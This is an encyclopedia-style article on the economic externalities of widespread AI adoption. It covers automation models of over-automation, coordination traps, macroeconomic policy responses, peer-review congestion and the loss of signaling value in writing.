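# Negative externalities of widespread AI adoption: lost industries, human attention and oversight

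## What an externality is and why AI adoption might create one

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person or organization that took it. Economists usually explain the idea with pollution, but some now apply it to artificial intelligence. When many firms, people and public bodies adopt AI at the same time, each may save money or time while others who had no say in the decision bear part of the cost. They might include a shopkeeper whose customers have lost their jobs, a journal editor with three times as many manuscripts to read, or a benefit claimant who cannot find an official able to explain a refusal. People disagree about how large these costs are, whether they count as externalities, and whether anyone could avoid them by declining to adopt AI while others do.

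### Costs that waste resources and costs that only move money

Factory smoke is the everyday example. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou described how smoke damaged a town's buildings and vegetables and made residents spend more on laundry, cleaning and artificial light. None of these costs appear in the factory's accounts. Suppose the factory spends $8 to make an article and sells it for $10 to a buyer who values it at exactly $10, while the smoke costs the neighbours $3. The owner earns $2 and has a reason to keep producing, but the town as a whole is $1 poorer for each article. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that producers generally make too much when they ignore costs that fall on others. Pigou's remedy was a charge equal to the harm, which economists now call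 a Pigouvian tax. In this example, a $3 charge would turn the owner's profit into a $1 loss, giving the owner a reason to stop.

When a railway ruins a canal, Pigou thought it a fallacy to count the canal owners' loss as a social cost, even though they had no part in the decision and the railway does not compensate them. Suppose the canal spends $6 to carry a ton and charges $10, earning $4. The railway must charge less than $6 to win that ton for good, because at any higher price the canal would cut its own price and keep the cargo. The shipper then saves more than $4, which is more than the canal's owners lose. Their loss is a transfer to the shipper, and the country carries its goods more cheaply. Pigou also thought that protecting the canal would slow invention, since people improve methods faster when they can watch the best ones at work.

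The canal's loss is a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on others that works only through prices. In standard theory, it is not a market failure when markets are complete and competitive. Markets are complete, roughly, when people can insure against any change in their fortunes and borrow to get through it, which a laid-off clerk generally cannot do. Where markets are incomplete, the buyers' gains need not make up for the harm to those who lose. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites one such case from Beraja and Zorzi (2025), who showed that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot borrow enough while they look for new work.

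A ruined industry may or may not be a social loss. If AI closes a translation agency because its customers now get acceptable translations for a few cents, the agency's loss is like the canal's. A local newspaper is a harder case, because residents who never bought a copy may still have benefited from a reporter's presence at council meetings, as ships benefit from a lighthouse whose owner cannot charge them. If the paper closes, no reader's saving makes up for the loss of that benefit. Pigou's proof also covers only the owners of old machines, not the wages of the people who worked them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that when workers are displaced they spend less, so other firms lose sales, which they call a demand externality. Critics reply that this loss is pecuniary too.

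### A technology in use everywhere at once

Economists describe the steam engine, electricity and the internet as general-purpose technologies. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, such technologies apply across many industries, keep improving, and combine with other innovations and make them more valuable. The survey finds that AI has all three features.

How widely a technology is adopted matters because the canal story ends well only if people have alternatives. A bargeman could look for work on the railway or in a mill. A shop that lost trade when one employer closed could sell to people the closure had not affected, and a customer who disliked one firm's automated service could switch to a rival that still employed people. If most sectors adopt the same technology within a few years, all of these alternatives could shrink at the same time.

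Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has mostly corrected itself in the past, because new tasks and occupations appeared as old ones disappeared. They worry about the interval before the new work arrives, and cite research by Autor and colleagues (2024), who found that over the past four decades displacement has intensified while new work has not always kept pace. They also cite an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) that roughly 80% of American workers hold jobs with some tasks that language models could automate. That figure measures potential exposure rather than job losses, since a job can continue after some of its tasks are automated.

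Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". But by May 2026 he was describing automation as a multiplier of output and citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource overall when it becomes cheaper to use. Similarly, if legal advice or software became cheaper, people could buy so much more of it that lawyers and programmers stay busy.

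A general-purpose technology may leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into because it affects many industries at once, but it also tends to prompt further inventions, which may create new jobs. *AI and the Economy* predicts that AI's indirect effects through such inventions could be much larger than its immediate productivity gains.

### Why talking helps in one kind of trap and not in another

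Firms that see a shared loss coming could agree to slow down, but whether the agreement would work depends on what each firm would do after making it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off when everyone makes it. Suppose two companies sell to each other's employees, and both would earn more if neither automated. If its rival keeps its staff, a company that automates keeps all the savings on wages and bears only part of the resulting fall in sales. If the rival automates, sales fall anyway, and a company that keeps its staff loses sales without saving on wages. Either way, a company earns more by automating. Even if the two managers agree that restraint would benefit them both, each still has the same reason to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that firms in a competitive market face this dilemma,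 and that only something that changes the gain from automating, such as a tax, would hold them back.

A coordination trap is a bad outcome that persists because each party's best choice depends on what the others do, even though a better stable outcome exists. In a bank run, the usual example, depositors rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so, though they would leave it in the bank if others did. A believable public assurance can stop the run, because once depositors expect others to stay calm, none of them gains by rushing to withdraw.

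The same situation can fit either description. Employers might screen job applications by machine because applicants send hundreds of machine-written letters, while applicants send hundreds because no person reads them. If each side would return to a few letters read with care as long as the other did too, a large job board could announce a new norm and it would hold. But if an applicant would still gain by sending hundreds of letters when everyone else sent five, the norm would collapse without enforcement. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a race of this general kind, in which heavier use of AI by others raises the standard against which each person is judged. Everyone would prefer less use, but each person still has a reason to keep using AI heavily. Whether discussion could end such a race depends on what a single person would do after everyone else had cut back.

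### The three costs at issue

The loss of industries is the most familiar harm. Firms and occupations shrink because AI now does their work, or because their customers have lost income. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on which harms an AI tax might target, lists weaker purchasing power, greater reliance on social support and lower payroll tax revenue among the possible effects of replacing workers. It also notes that displacement is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity growth, or from cases where AI helps workers do more.

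Human attention is the limited time and care that people have for reading, judging and checking. AI can use it up through flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of submissions that strains whoever must process them. People can also withdraw it by letting AI think for them and losing the habit of thinking for themselves. *Cognitive Debt* treats a society's ability to check AI output as a public good, which means that nobody can be shut out of the benefit and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Everyone gains from living among people who can spot an error, but no individual has much reason to stay in practice for the sake of strangers. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model. Decision-makers in the model place some value on the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but less than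 society does, so they use more AI than would be best overall.

Governance is the least tangible of the three. Laws, regulators and public bodies depend on people who can notice, judge and correct harm in time. They also depend on human oversight, which is a person's real ability to understand, check and overrule what an AI system does. An agency that replaces its experienced staff with AI may save money and lose some of that ability. The other two costs then become harder to correct, because a government will not tax or regulate a harm it cannot see.

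These harms fit the definition of an externality to different degrees. Flooding is most like the smoke, because when an editor loses an hour to a worthless manuscript, nobody else gains it. Lost industries are the most open to the objection that one group's loss is another group's saving. The harm to governance is clearly more than a price effect, but it is very hard to quantify.

### How the argument runs and where it can fail

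The argument starts with a private gain in productivity, which leads through competitive pressure to a cost that everyone shares. It depends on each of the following links.

1. A firm or person gains by using AI. This link fails where the effort of fitting AI into existing work eats up the saving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this by assuming that each further task is harder to automate than the last.
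2. Rivals have to follow or fall behind. They may not have to if customers will pay extra for human work. A firm without rivals is also different: a monopolist bears the whole fall in sales that its layoffs cause, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find no excess automation there.
3. Adoption removes something that others relied on, such as workers' spending or an official's judgment. It removes little if AI mostly assists people, or if displaced workers soon earn as much elsewhere. The income replacement rate is the share of a displaced worker's lost wage that new work or transfers restore. At a rate of 100% the excess automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model disappears, and above that firms automate too little. They expect the rate to stay lower, because workers displaced in earlier episodes suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.
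4. The loss falls on outsiders, and nobody else gains an equal amount. If the loss is purely pecuniary and markets work well, this link breaks.
5. Nobody corrects the harm. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the affected parties can sometimes bargain their way out, as when a landlord pays a polluter to cut its smoke and recovers the money in higher rents. Helbling notes that this requires clear property rights, cheap bargaining and equally well-informed parties. Those conditions look unlikely where millions of people each bear a small part of the cost.

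Even if all five hold, AI could still do far more good than harm. A negative externality means only that people use AI more than would be best. In the *Predictive Assistance* model, moderate use of AI can benefit both the individual and society, and the harm comes from heavier use.

### Origins and the competing views

The economic ideas behind this argument are older than AI. Pigou described the gap between private and social returns and made the case for taxes or subsidies to close it. Herbert Simon added the idea that attention is a scarce resource. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a remark that Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, traces to a 1971 essay. Hapgood (2018), a blog on digital media, credits Simon with shifting the discussion from the supply of information to the people who have to absorb it. In a passage quoted by Jonaityte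 and Warglien in *Attention and Organizations*, Simon described the practical problem as how to divide limited attention among too many sources. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, gave an early list of AI's external costs, including excessive automation, damage to competition and privacy, and harm to political debate. Acemoglu said then that there was no conclusive evidence that these costs were imminent or substantial. He blamed the way companies and governments were using AI rather than the technology itself, and doubted that more competition would be enough to contain the costs. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, added that some of the new work AI creates may itself do harm, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation.

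There are four views on this, and a person can hold more than one. One is that competition makes firms automate too much, because each firm keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting loss in demand. Another is that AI uses up human attention and shared knowledge, which everyone relies on but nobody has enough reason to maintain. A third is that replacing workers with AI weakens the institutions that serve the public, because those workers helped keep the institutions accountable. The opposing view is that these are the ordinary downsides of a useful technology, and that lower prices, new work and gradual adjustment will make up for them, as they have before.

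## The view that competition makes firms automate too much

A business that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but the staff spent those wages on things that other businesses sell. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), Alex Imas asks who will buy the extra output if AI automates most labour and the share of income paid as wages collapses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026, revised June 2026) that firms would not stop well short of that point to protect their own market. In their model, every firm can see the fall in demand coming but still automates more than is good for firms as a group.

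### Who bears the lost sales

The model has a single sector with N identical firms. People do all the work at first, and each firm decides what share of its tasks to automate. A task costs w when a person does it and c when AI does it, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Fitting AI into existing work also has a cost, which rises with each further task at a rate set by the friction k.

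Automation also reduces sales. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's product. If η is the income replacement rate, each displaced worker is left (1 − η)w short. Each automated task therefore costs the sector

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. Because the firms charge the same price and divide the market equally, the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest.

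A firm deciding alone keeps automating until the saving from one more task only just covers the friction and its own share of the lost sales. If α is the share of tasks automated, that happens when s = kα + ℓ/N. If the firms decided together, with the aim of maximizing their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and stop when s = kα + ℓ. Solving for α gives both rates and the gap between them:

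- each firm deciding alone: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k
- all firms deciding together: α = (s − ℓ)/k
- over-automation: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

These formulas apply as long as both rates lie between zero and 100%. The best rate for a firm deciding alone depends on how many rivals it has, but not on whether it expects them to hold back or to replace all their workers, so knowing what is coming does not change its choice.

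Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | cost of a task done by a person | 1 |
| c | cost of the same task done by AI | 0.30 |
| s | saving per automated task | 0.70 |
| λ | share of income that workers spend in the sector | 0.50 |
| η | income replacement rate | 0.30 |
| ℓ | sales lost per automated task | 0.35 |
| k | friction | 1 |
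| N | number of firms | 7 |

Each firm bears a seventh of the 0.35 in lost sales, or 0.05, and so automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would automate 35%. Compared with no automation, profit averaged over all of a firm's tasks rises by about 0.016 per task at the 65% rate and by 0.061 at the 35% rate, so the firms forgo nearly three-quarters of the profit they could have gained from automation. Workers' total income, including whatever replaces lost wages, falls to about 55% of its old level at the 65% rate, compared with about 76% at the 35% rate.

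The 35% rate is the best one for owners alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore describe over-automation as waste that hurts both owners and workers, not as a transfer from one to the other.

### A prisoner's dilemma between two firms

The conflict between private and joint interest is strongest when AI is equally easy to fit to every task (k = 0). Each firm then automates either every task or none. Suppose there are two firms, with w = 1, c = 0.6, λ = 0.8 and η = 0.2. Automating a task saves a firm 0.40 but reduces total sales by 0.64, and each firm bears 0.32 of that loss. The table shows one firm's change in profit per task, compared with when neither automates.

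| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its staff | 0 | −0.32 |
| Firm automates | 0.08 | −0.24 |

Either way the firm earns 0.08 more by automating, so both automate and end up 0.24 per task worse off than if neither had.

The dilemma arises only when the saving per task is larger than the firm's own share of the lost sales (0.32 here) but smaller than the whole loss (0.64). If AI saved less than 0.32, neither firm would automate, and if it saved more than 0.64, both would automate and end up better off. In the seven-firm example, the friction weakens the effect, and firms still end up slightly better off than before AI arrived.

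### Why competition, better AI and lower wages do not close the gap

As the number of competitors grows, each firm's share of the lost sales shrinks. With the other values in the seven-firm example unchanged, a monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms would automate 52.5%, and a very large number would approach 70%, which is twice the best joint rate. Competition in this example weakens a firm's only reason for restraint, contrary to the usual expectation that it makes firms serve the public better. Free entry does not solve the problem, because new firms divide the loss further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect over-automation to be worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, rather than among dominant technology companies.

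AI can improve by becoming more productive or by becoming cheaper, and the effects differ. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates faster than its rivals sells a larger share of the sector's output and takes a larger share of its revenue, which gives it an extra reason to automate. Its rivals have the same reason, so they all automate more and market shares end up where they started. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. The automation rate that would be best for the firms jointly does not change, because total spending in the model depends on people's incomes and not on how much the firms produce, so extra output sells at a lower price. The gap between that rate and the rate firms actually choose therefore widens.

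If AI becomes cheaper without producing more, the saving grows by the same amount for a firm deciding alone and for firms deciding together. Both automation rates rise, and the gap between them stays the same until they reach the 100% limit, where it disappears. In the seven-firm example, the gap would disappear if the friction fell from 1 to 0.3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against taking comfort from this, because full automation has then become the most profitable choice even for firms acting together, and it is still unclear how people without wages would get an income.

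Wages might also fall as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which would give firms less reason to automate. This effect is an important stabilizer in the earlier models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, on which this one builds. But a lower wage changes only the size of the lost sales, and each firm still bears just a seventh of them. If the wage in the example falls by 20%, firms automate 46% of tasks, though 22% would be best for them. Automation stops only when the wage has fallen by about 68%, to 0.32, just above AI's cost of 0.30.

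### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, the sector's output stays constant because people and AI produce the same amount per task, and the price adjusts until everything sells. When displaced workers spend less, the price falls and other buyers get the goods those workers can no longer afford. At the 65% rate, the price per unit is about 0.23 lower, on a scale where a person's wage per task is 1. This looks much like Pigou's canal. The firms lose revenue, but the remaining buyers save money, and the model's measure of welfare includes profits and workers' incomes but not buyers' savings.

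The omission affects the results. In the seven-firm example, a planner who gave workers' income one-third of the weight and profits two-thirds would allow no automation, even though AI does the work for less than a third of the cost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of the difficulty when they discuss more productive AI. They write that their measure, which adds up money and not goods, understates the real gains in consumption, and they do not claim that such AI makes society worse off on balance. The basic model has no way for weak demand to leave people or equipment idle, which it would need to show that lost spending is wasted and not merely passed on.

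It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. The reasoning is that wealthy people already own the mass-market goods they want, so they put extra income into luxuries or savings, and that a maker of cheap furniture cannot quickly switch to making yachts. Relaxing the assumption reduces the excess automation only slightly. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, firms in the example would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, while the best joint rate would remain 35%.

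Who owns the gains from automation may matter more than how the owners spend them. *The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices and wages adjust freely and households can own a share of those gains but cannot fully insure themselves against losing income. In the model, total consumption tends to rise when AI greatly increases productivity and ownership is broad. It tends to fall when the people who lose work are poor and spend most of what they earn, while a few people own the gains.

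The model has only one sector, so its results depend heavily on λ, the share of income that workers spend in that sector. A value of one half is plausible if the "sector" means all mass-market goods, but not if it means customer support or accounting. If λ is 5%, the gap in the seven-firm example shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would reply that the rest of the lost spending harms other sectors, whose losses the automating firms ignore completely, so they regard a single sector as a conservative choice. But a wider economy also gives displaced workers more places to find jobs and owners more places to spend, so the direction of the error is less certain than they suggest.

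The model's single period could also make it understate or overstate the problem. Firms cannot easily undo large investments in AI, which makes early mistakes costlier than the model implies. But a single period leaves no time for people to retrain or for new occupations to appear, and these would raise the income replacement rate, η. If η rose above 1, firms would automate too little, since most of the extra sales to better-paid workers would go to their rivals. With η at 1.2 in the seven-firm example, firms would automate 71% of tasks when 80% would be best for them, and the right correction would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that building data centres and power supplies could create better-paid jobs, but they doubt that η will rise that far.

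Their argument implies that profits would fall alongside mass layoffs, which observers could check. A technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits, so this combination would be hard to explain without something like the lost demand they describe. They suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They concede that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show, and that it may never show if displaced workers find new income quickly enough.

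### Where keeping staff can also be stable

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do, so there is only one possible outcome. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from the same loss of workers' spending but reach a different conclusion. They consider a region where law offices, design studios and similar businesses all use generative AI already. Each firm can keep a team of specialists who work with the AI, or let the AI take over much of the team's work. The team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying its AI fees. But the firm has to pay the team's salaries even when business is slow, while its AI fees rise and fall with the number of client jobs.

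Whether a team pays for itself therefore depends on how much firms sell, which depends partly on what other firms pay their staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team costs $1 million a year and its members spend half their wages on local services. Clients from outside the region spend $4.75 million per firm, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. After AI fees, a firm with a team keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales, and a firm without one keeps 50 cents. If all firms keep their teams, each has sales of $5.25 million. If all automate, sales drop to $4.75 million. A single firm is too small to affect total sales, and its profit is as follows.

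| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | $2.675 million | $2.325 million |
| Firm automates | $2.625 million | $2.375 million |

Here each firm does best by doing what the others do. A firm loses $50,000 if it automates while the others keep their teams, or if it rebuilds its team after the others have automated. Either situation can last, although every firm earns $300,000 more when they all keep their teams. This is a coordination trap, not a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's title refers to the "big push", an older theory of economic development in which factories become profitable if many open at once, because their workers buy one another's products.

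Banerjee and Wang suppose that firms reorganize at different times and think ahead. Starting from the same number of surviving teams, firms may rebuild if they expect local demand to recover, or automate if they expect it to shrink, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. An improvement in AI can also lead a region to automate even though the outcome with teams is still possible and would be more profitable for everyone.

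The proposed remedies also differ. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model calls for a lasting change in incentives, and of the policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task fully closes the gap. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, much as makers of petrol cars buy credits from makers of electric ones. The payment would cost the government nothing and would fall to zero once every firm had a team again. Because rebuilding teams is expensive, they find that a region with very few teams left may do better to let automation continue.

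Much of the argument depends on the assumption that a team earns more from each dollar of sales than AI does alone. In lines of work where AI alone earns at least as much, there is no second stable outcome. The two outcomes are more likely to coexist when wages are rigid and when displaced workers are slow to replace their earnings. Banerjee and Wang count the welfare of the region's workers and firm owners but leave out the company that supplies the AI, and part of what the region loses goes to that company as income.

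### Payments that leave the economy

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem eases when owners spend their profits in the sector. In Banerjee and Wang's model, however, local ownership can make the trap more likely, because even locally owned firms pay AI fees to a supplier outside the region, and each dollar that leaves would otherwise have passed through several local businesses.

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies the same leak for a whole country that imports its AI. Firms there adopt AI when it lowers their own costs. They ignore the drop in wages as displaced workers crowd into other jobs, and the loss of domestic income when AI fees go abroad. The country can therefore become poorer even though each firm that adopted AI became more efficient.

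The danger is greater if one supplier dominates. Athey and Scott Morton identify conditions in which a higher price for AI harms displaced workers again, although it would normally help them by giving firms a reason to hire some of them back. AI is cheap at first and pushes down the workers' wages. The supplier then raises its price, but not enough to make firms rehire them, and the goods they buy cost more. A supplier that charges firms a fixed access fee as well as a usage fee can also reduce the number of firms and the variety of products. Capping one fee does not help much, because the supplier can raise the other.

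The lower wages are a price effect, and the fees paid abroad are a loss to one country and a gain to another. But high prices set by a dominant supplier are a familiar market failure, because they discourage people from buying things that cost less to provide than they are worth. This is a reason to favor competition among AI suppliers, even if competition among their customers leads to too much automation.

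### Whether policy can make up for the lost demand

Most of the wages that displaced workers lose become someone else's income. Automation shifts money towards owners, who save more of it. In an economy without frictions, the extra saving would lower interest rates until other people borrowed and spent the money, so total spending would hold up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that the lost sales would then be a pecuniary externality and would not justify a corrective tax. They argue that the loss is real if interest rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. Their model has no interest rate, so they do not derive this claim from it.

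Borrowing limits are also central to Beraja and Zorzi's work, but there the harm that firms ignore falls on displaced workers. In their account, even a monopoly would automate too much, and the reason to slow automation is to protect those workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the harm is the sales that rival firms lose, so it disappears under monopoly and would justify restraint even to someone who cared only about profits.

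*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) provides the main reply to the idea of an unavoidable trap. Fornaro and Wolf agree that a firm deciding to automate ignores the sales that other firms will lose. In their model, which centres on interest rates, weak demand can leave people out of work, but a central bank can counter this.

In the model, advances in AI increase the share of tasks that machines can do, which also raises the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a share of their income that rises as they grow richer. In a numerical example, owners' share of income rises from 40% to 43%, and the amount the economy could produce at full employment rises by 10%.

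Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real (after-inflation) interest rate unchanged. Workers have less to spend, so firms sell less and have less reason to invest. By Fornaro and Wolf's formula, output ends up about 7% lower than before AI arrived and workers' total income about 12% lower, while owners' income stays the same. Sales can fall even at the firms that automated. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, because automation that raises one firm's profit can reduce every firm's sales when all firms automate.

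If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same AI-driven automation produces a boom rather than a slump. Investment rises first, as firms buy the equipment to automate. Workers' consumption falls at first because their share of income drops before the new equipment is in place. It later rises above its old level because their 57% share of the larger output is worth more than their 60% share of the original.

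Fornaro and Wolf do not think this response would be easy, partly because it could raise inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices, even though people generally expect higher productivity to hold prices down. In the early years, a central bank could face rapid productivity growth, a weak job market and above-target inflation at once. If it insisted on stable prices, it would have to accept fewer jobs.

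The other difficulty comes after the investment boom fades. Workers' lower share of income then reduces demand, and the interest rate needed for full employment falls below its starting level. If that rate drops below zero, the central bank cannot cut that far, and the economy gets stuck with unemployment and weak investment. This is one of the conditions under which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the lost demand is real. The economy in Fornaro and Wolf's example gets stuck this way, but its real return on bonds starts at only about 0.5%, which leaves little room to cut. An economy that started with higher rates would have more room.

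They therefore recommend that governments subsidize employment or cut taxes on labour. In their model a tax on owners pays for the subsidy. The subsidy lowers the cost of employing people, which restrains inflation, and raises workers' incomes, which supports demand. They assume it is too small to make firms reverse any automation, so the economy keeps the productivity gain, whereas the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose works by giving up some of that gain. In a slump the subsidy encourages investment, because firms expect to sell more, but at full employment it pushes interest rates up and crowds out some of the investment that later growth depends on.

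Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely outcome. They describe their numbers as speculative and leave out the possibility that AI will speed up scientific discovery, which could raise investment and spending well before any shortage of demand appeared. Their result also concerns workers as a group. A central bank can keep total employment up without restoring the pay of the people who lost their jobs, and the model cannot show what happens to those people because it treats all workers as alike.

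## The view that AI uses up human attention and shared knowledge

With AI, writing takes almost no effort, but reading still takes human time. A central bank can make up for missing spending, but it cannot give editors more hours in the week. AI also removes clues that readers used to decide what deserved their attention. It draws on human sources to answer questions while diverting the visits, income and recognition that kept people producing those sources.

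### Longer queues and hastier reading

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, treat a journal's reviewers as a single queue. If reviewers can handle μ papers a week and M papers arrive, the expected time in review, in weeks, is

T = 1/(μ − M)

as long as μ is larger than M. The wait depends on spare capacity. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 papers a week. With 80 submissions, there is room for 20 more, and a paper takes a twentieth of a week. With 95, there is room for only five more, and a paper takes a fifth of a week. Submissions have risen by 19%, but the wait has quadrupled. At 99 it would be a full week, and at 100 the backlog would grow without limit. Real journals are much slower than this. Bichler and Gopal use the formula for its shape, in which delay climbs ever more steeply as submissions approach capacity, and they assume that a journal cannot quickly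 find more reviewers.

Most of the delay caused by an extra paper falls on other authors. If weekly submissions rise from 95 to 96, each paper takes a quarter of a week, up from a fifth. That adds a twentieth of a week to each of the other 95 papers, or nearly five weeks in total. A rise from 80 to 81 would have delayed the other papers by only about a fifth of a week in total.

Reviewers can keep the queue short by reading less carefully. In a congested system, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers in the *Queue & AI* (2026) model become more selective about what they check just when risky drafts are more common. In the model in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026), a moderate increase in reviewers' errors lowers the average quality of a journal's accepted papers by 14%, and a doubling of errors lowers it by 22%.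 Every author wants better reviews, but review quality depends on a total burden that "no single author can shift".

Tang and colleagues also ask whether authors would voluntarily enter a lottery that rejects some papers unread. If authors care almost only about their own publications, the lottery achieves almost none of the possible improvement, but if they care mostly about the literature as a whole, it achieves more than 80%.

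The congestion argument fails if AI can review papers as well as it writes them, because reviewing capacity then grows along with submissions. Bichler and Gopal show that AI shortens the wait for review only if the time it saves reviewers and the papers it screens out outweigh the extra papers that easier writing brings in. For example, if AI does a fifth of the reviewing work on each paper, capacity rises from 100 papers to 125. The wait then gets shorter if submissions rise from 80 to 100, but a third longer if they rise to 110.

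AI can increasingly check whether a paper's code runs and its numbers agree, but a correct but trivial paper passes those checks, so someone still has to decide whether a paper matters. Bichler and Gopal say that a journal's judgments differ from AI's because accountable people make them, using criteria that a scholarly community controls. They do not claim that people judge importance better than AI does. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, argues that readers will let a journal delegate only so much judgment to AI before they stop trusting it, and that better software cannot remove this limit.

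### When more content makes people worse off

The same pressure exists in markets where nobody reviews anything and buyers search for themselves. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a buyer's net benefit from a digital product as

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the burden of searching through clutter. It rises with D, the amount of AI content on the market, and with β, which measures how much clutter bothers buyers; η only sets the scale. This burden falls on all buyers, including those who want only human work.

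Cheaper AI lowers prices but adds clutter, and the net effect depends on β. When β is 0.5, adding AI content always raises total welfare. At higher values, welfare rises at first and then falls. At 2.5 or more, further AI content reduces welfare sharply, partly because the buyers who care most about quality stop searching. Zhang and Zhang argue that settling who owns the training data would not fix the harm, since it comes from the volume of content. They propose a tax on the volume of AI output.

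Zhang and Zhang chose these values of β for illustration, so we can't tell from the model which case applies to a real market. A search tool that hid poor material would lower β, and AI may well provide one. The model also puts a ceiling on the quality of AI work, which matters less as AI improves. In this model, each additional item adds less clutter than the one before, whereas in the queue each adds more delay. The two models therefore differ on whether the first or the last wave of AI content does the most damage.

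### What polish used to tell a reader

Readers have always been selective about what they read in full. Suppose an editor receives 100 manuscripts, spends five minutes on each to discard the careless half, and then spends two hours on each of the other 50. The work takes about 108 hours. If AI makes all 100 look careful, the five-minute check no longer identifies the careless ones, and the editor needs 200 hours to read the same number of manuscripts.

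The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a difficult action can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply this theory to job applications. Writing a letter for a particular job used to take effort, so the letter showed that the applicant was capable and interested.

Making writing easier can even increase the effort needed to stand out. Suppose that being recognized as able is worth 10 hours of work to any applicant, and that each unit of polish in a letter takes an able applicant 1 hour and a weaker one 2. The able applicant must add five units, which take 5 hours, before the weaker one no longer gains by imitating the letter. Now suppose AI cuts the times to 0.5 and 0.6 hours. The weaker applicant gains by imitating until the letter has almost 17 units of polish, which take the able applicant about 8.3 hours.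 Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds this effect in a fuller model that includes the prices AI companies charge. AI assistance can leave society worse off even when employers still identify the best applicants. If standing out takes too much effort, strong and weak applicants may send the same letter, and employers can't use it to tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how much employers on Freelancer.com learned from written proposals before language models were common, then simulated the market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The total loss was only about 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals and the workers hired instead could do the jobs at lower cost. Employers came out slightly ahead because wages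 fell. Much of what able workers lost therefore went to other people, unlike hours spent in a queue, which benefit no one.

Even when polished prose is easy to produce, it can still help reviewers judge a paper. In Bichler and Gopal's model, capable researchers produce both better research and better prose, so among genuine papers good prose remains a clue to good research. Reviewers therefore have reason to keep rewarding it, which draws authors' time away from research. But if a journal also receives many worthless papers that are more polished than the average genuine one, polish becomes a warning sign.

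Acceptance by a journal signals a paper's quality, and the value of that signal to an author depends on the share of accepted papers that are genuine. As the journal accepts more worthless papers, the signal loses value, so fewer serious authors submit and the genuine share falls further. Bichler and Gopal find a tipping point beyond which serious authors abandon the journal altogether.

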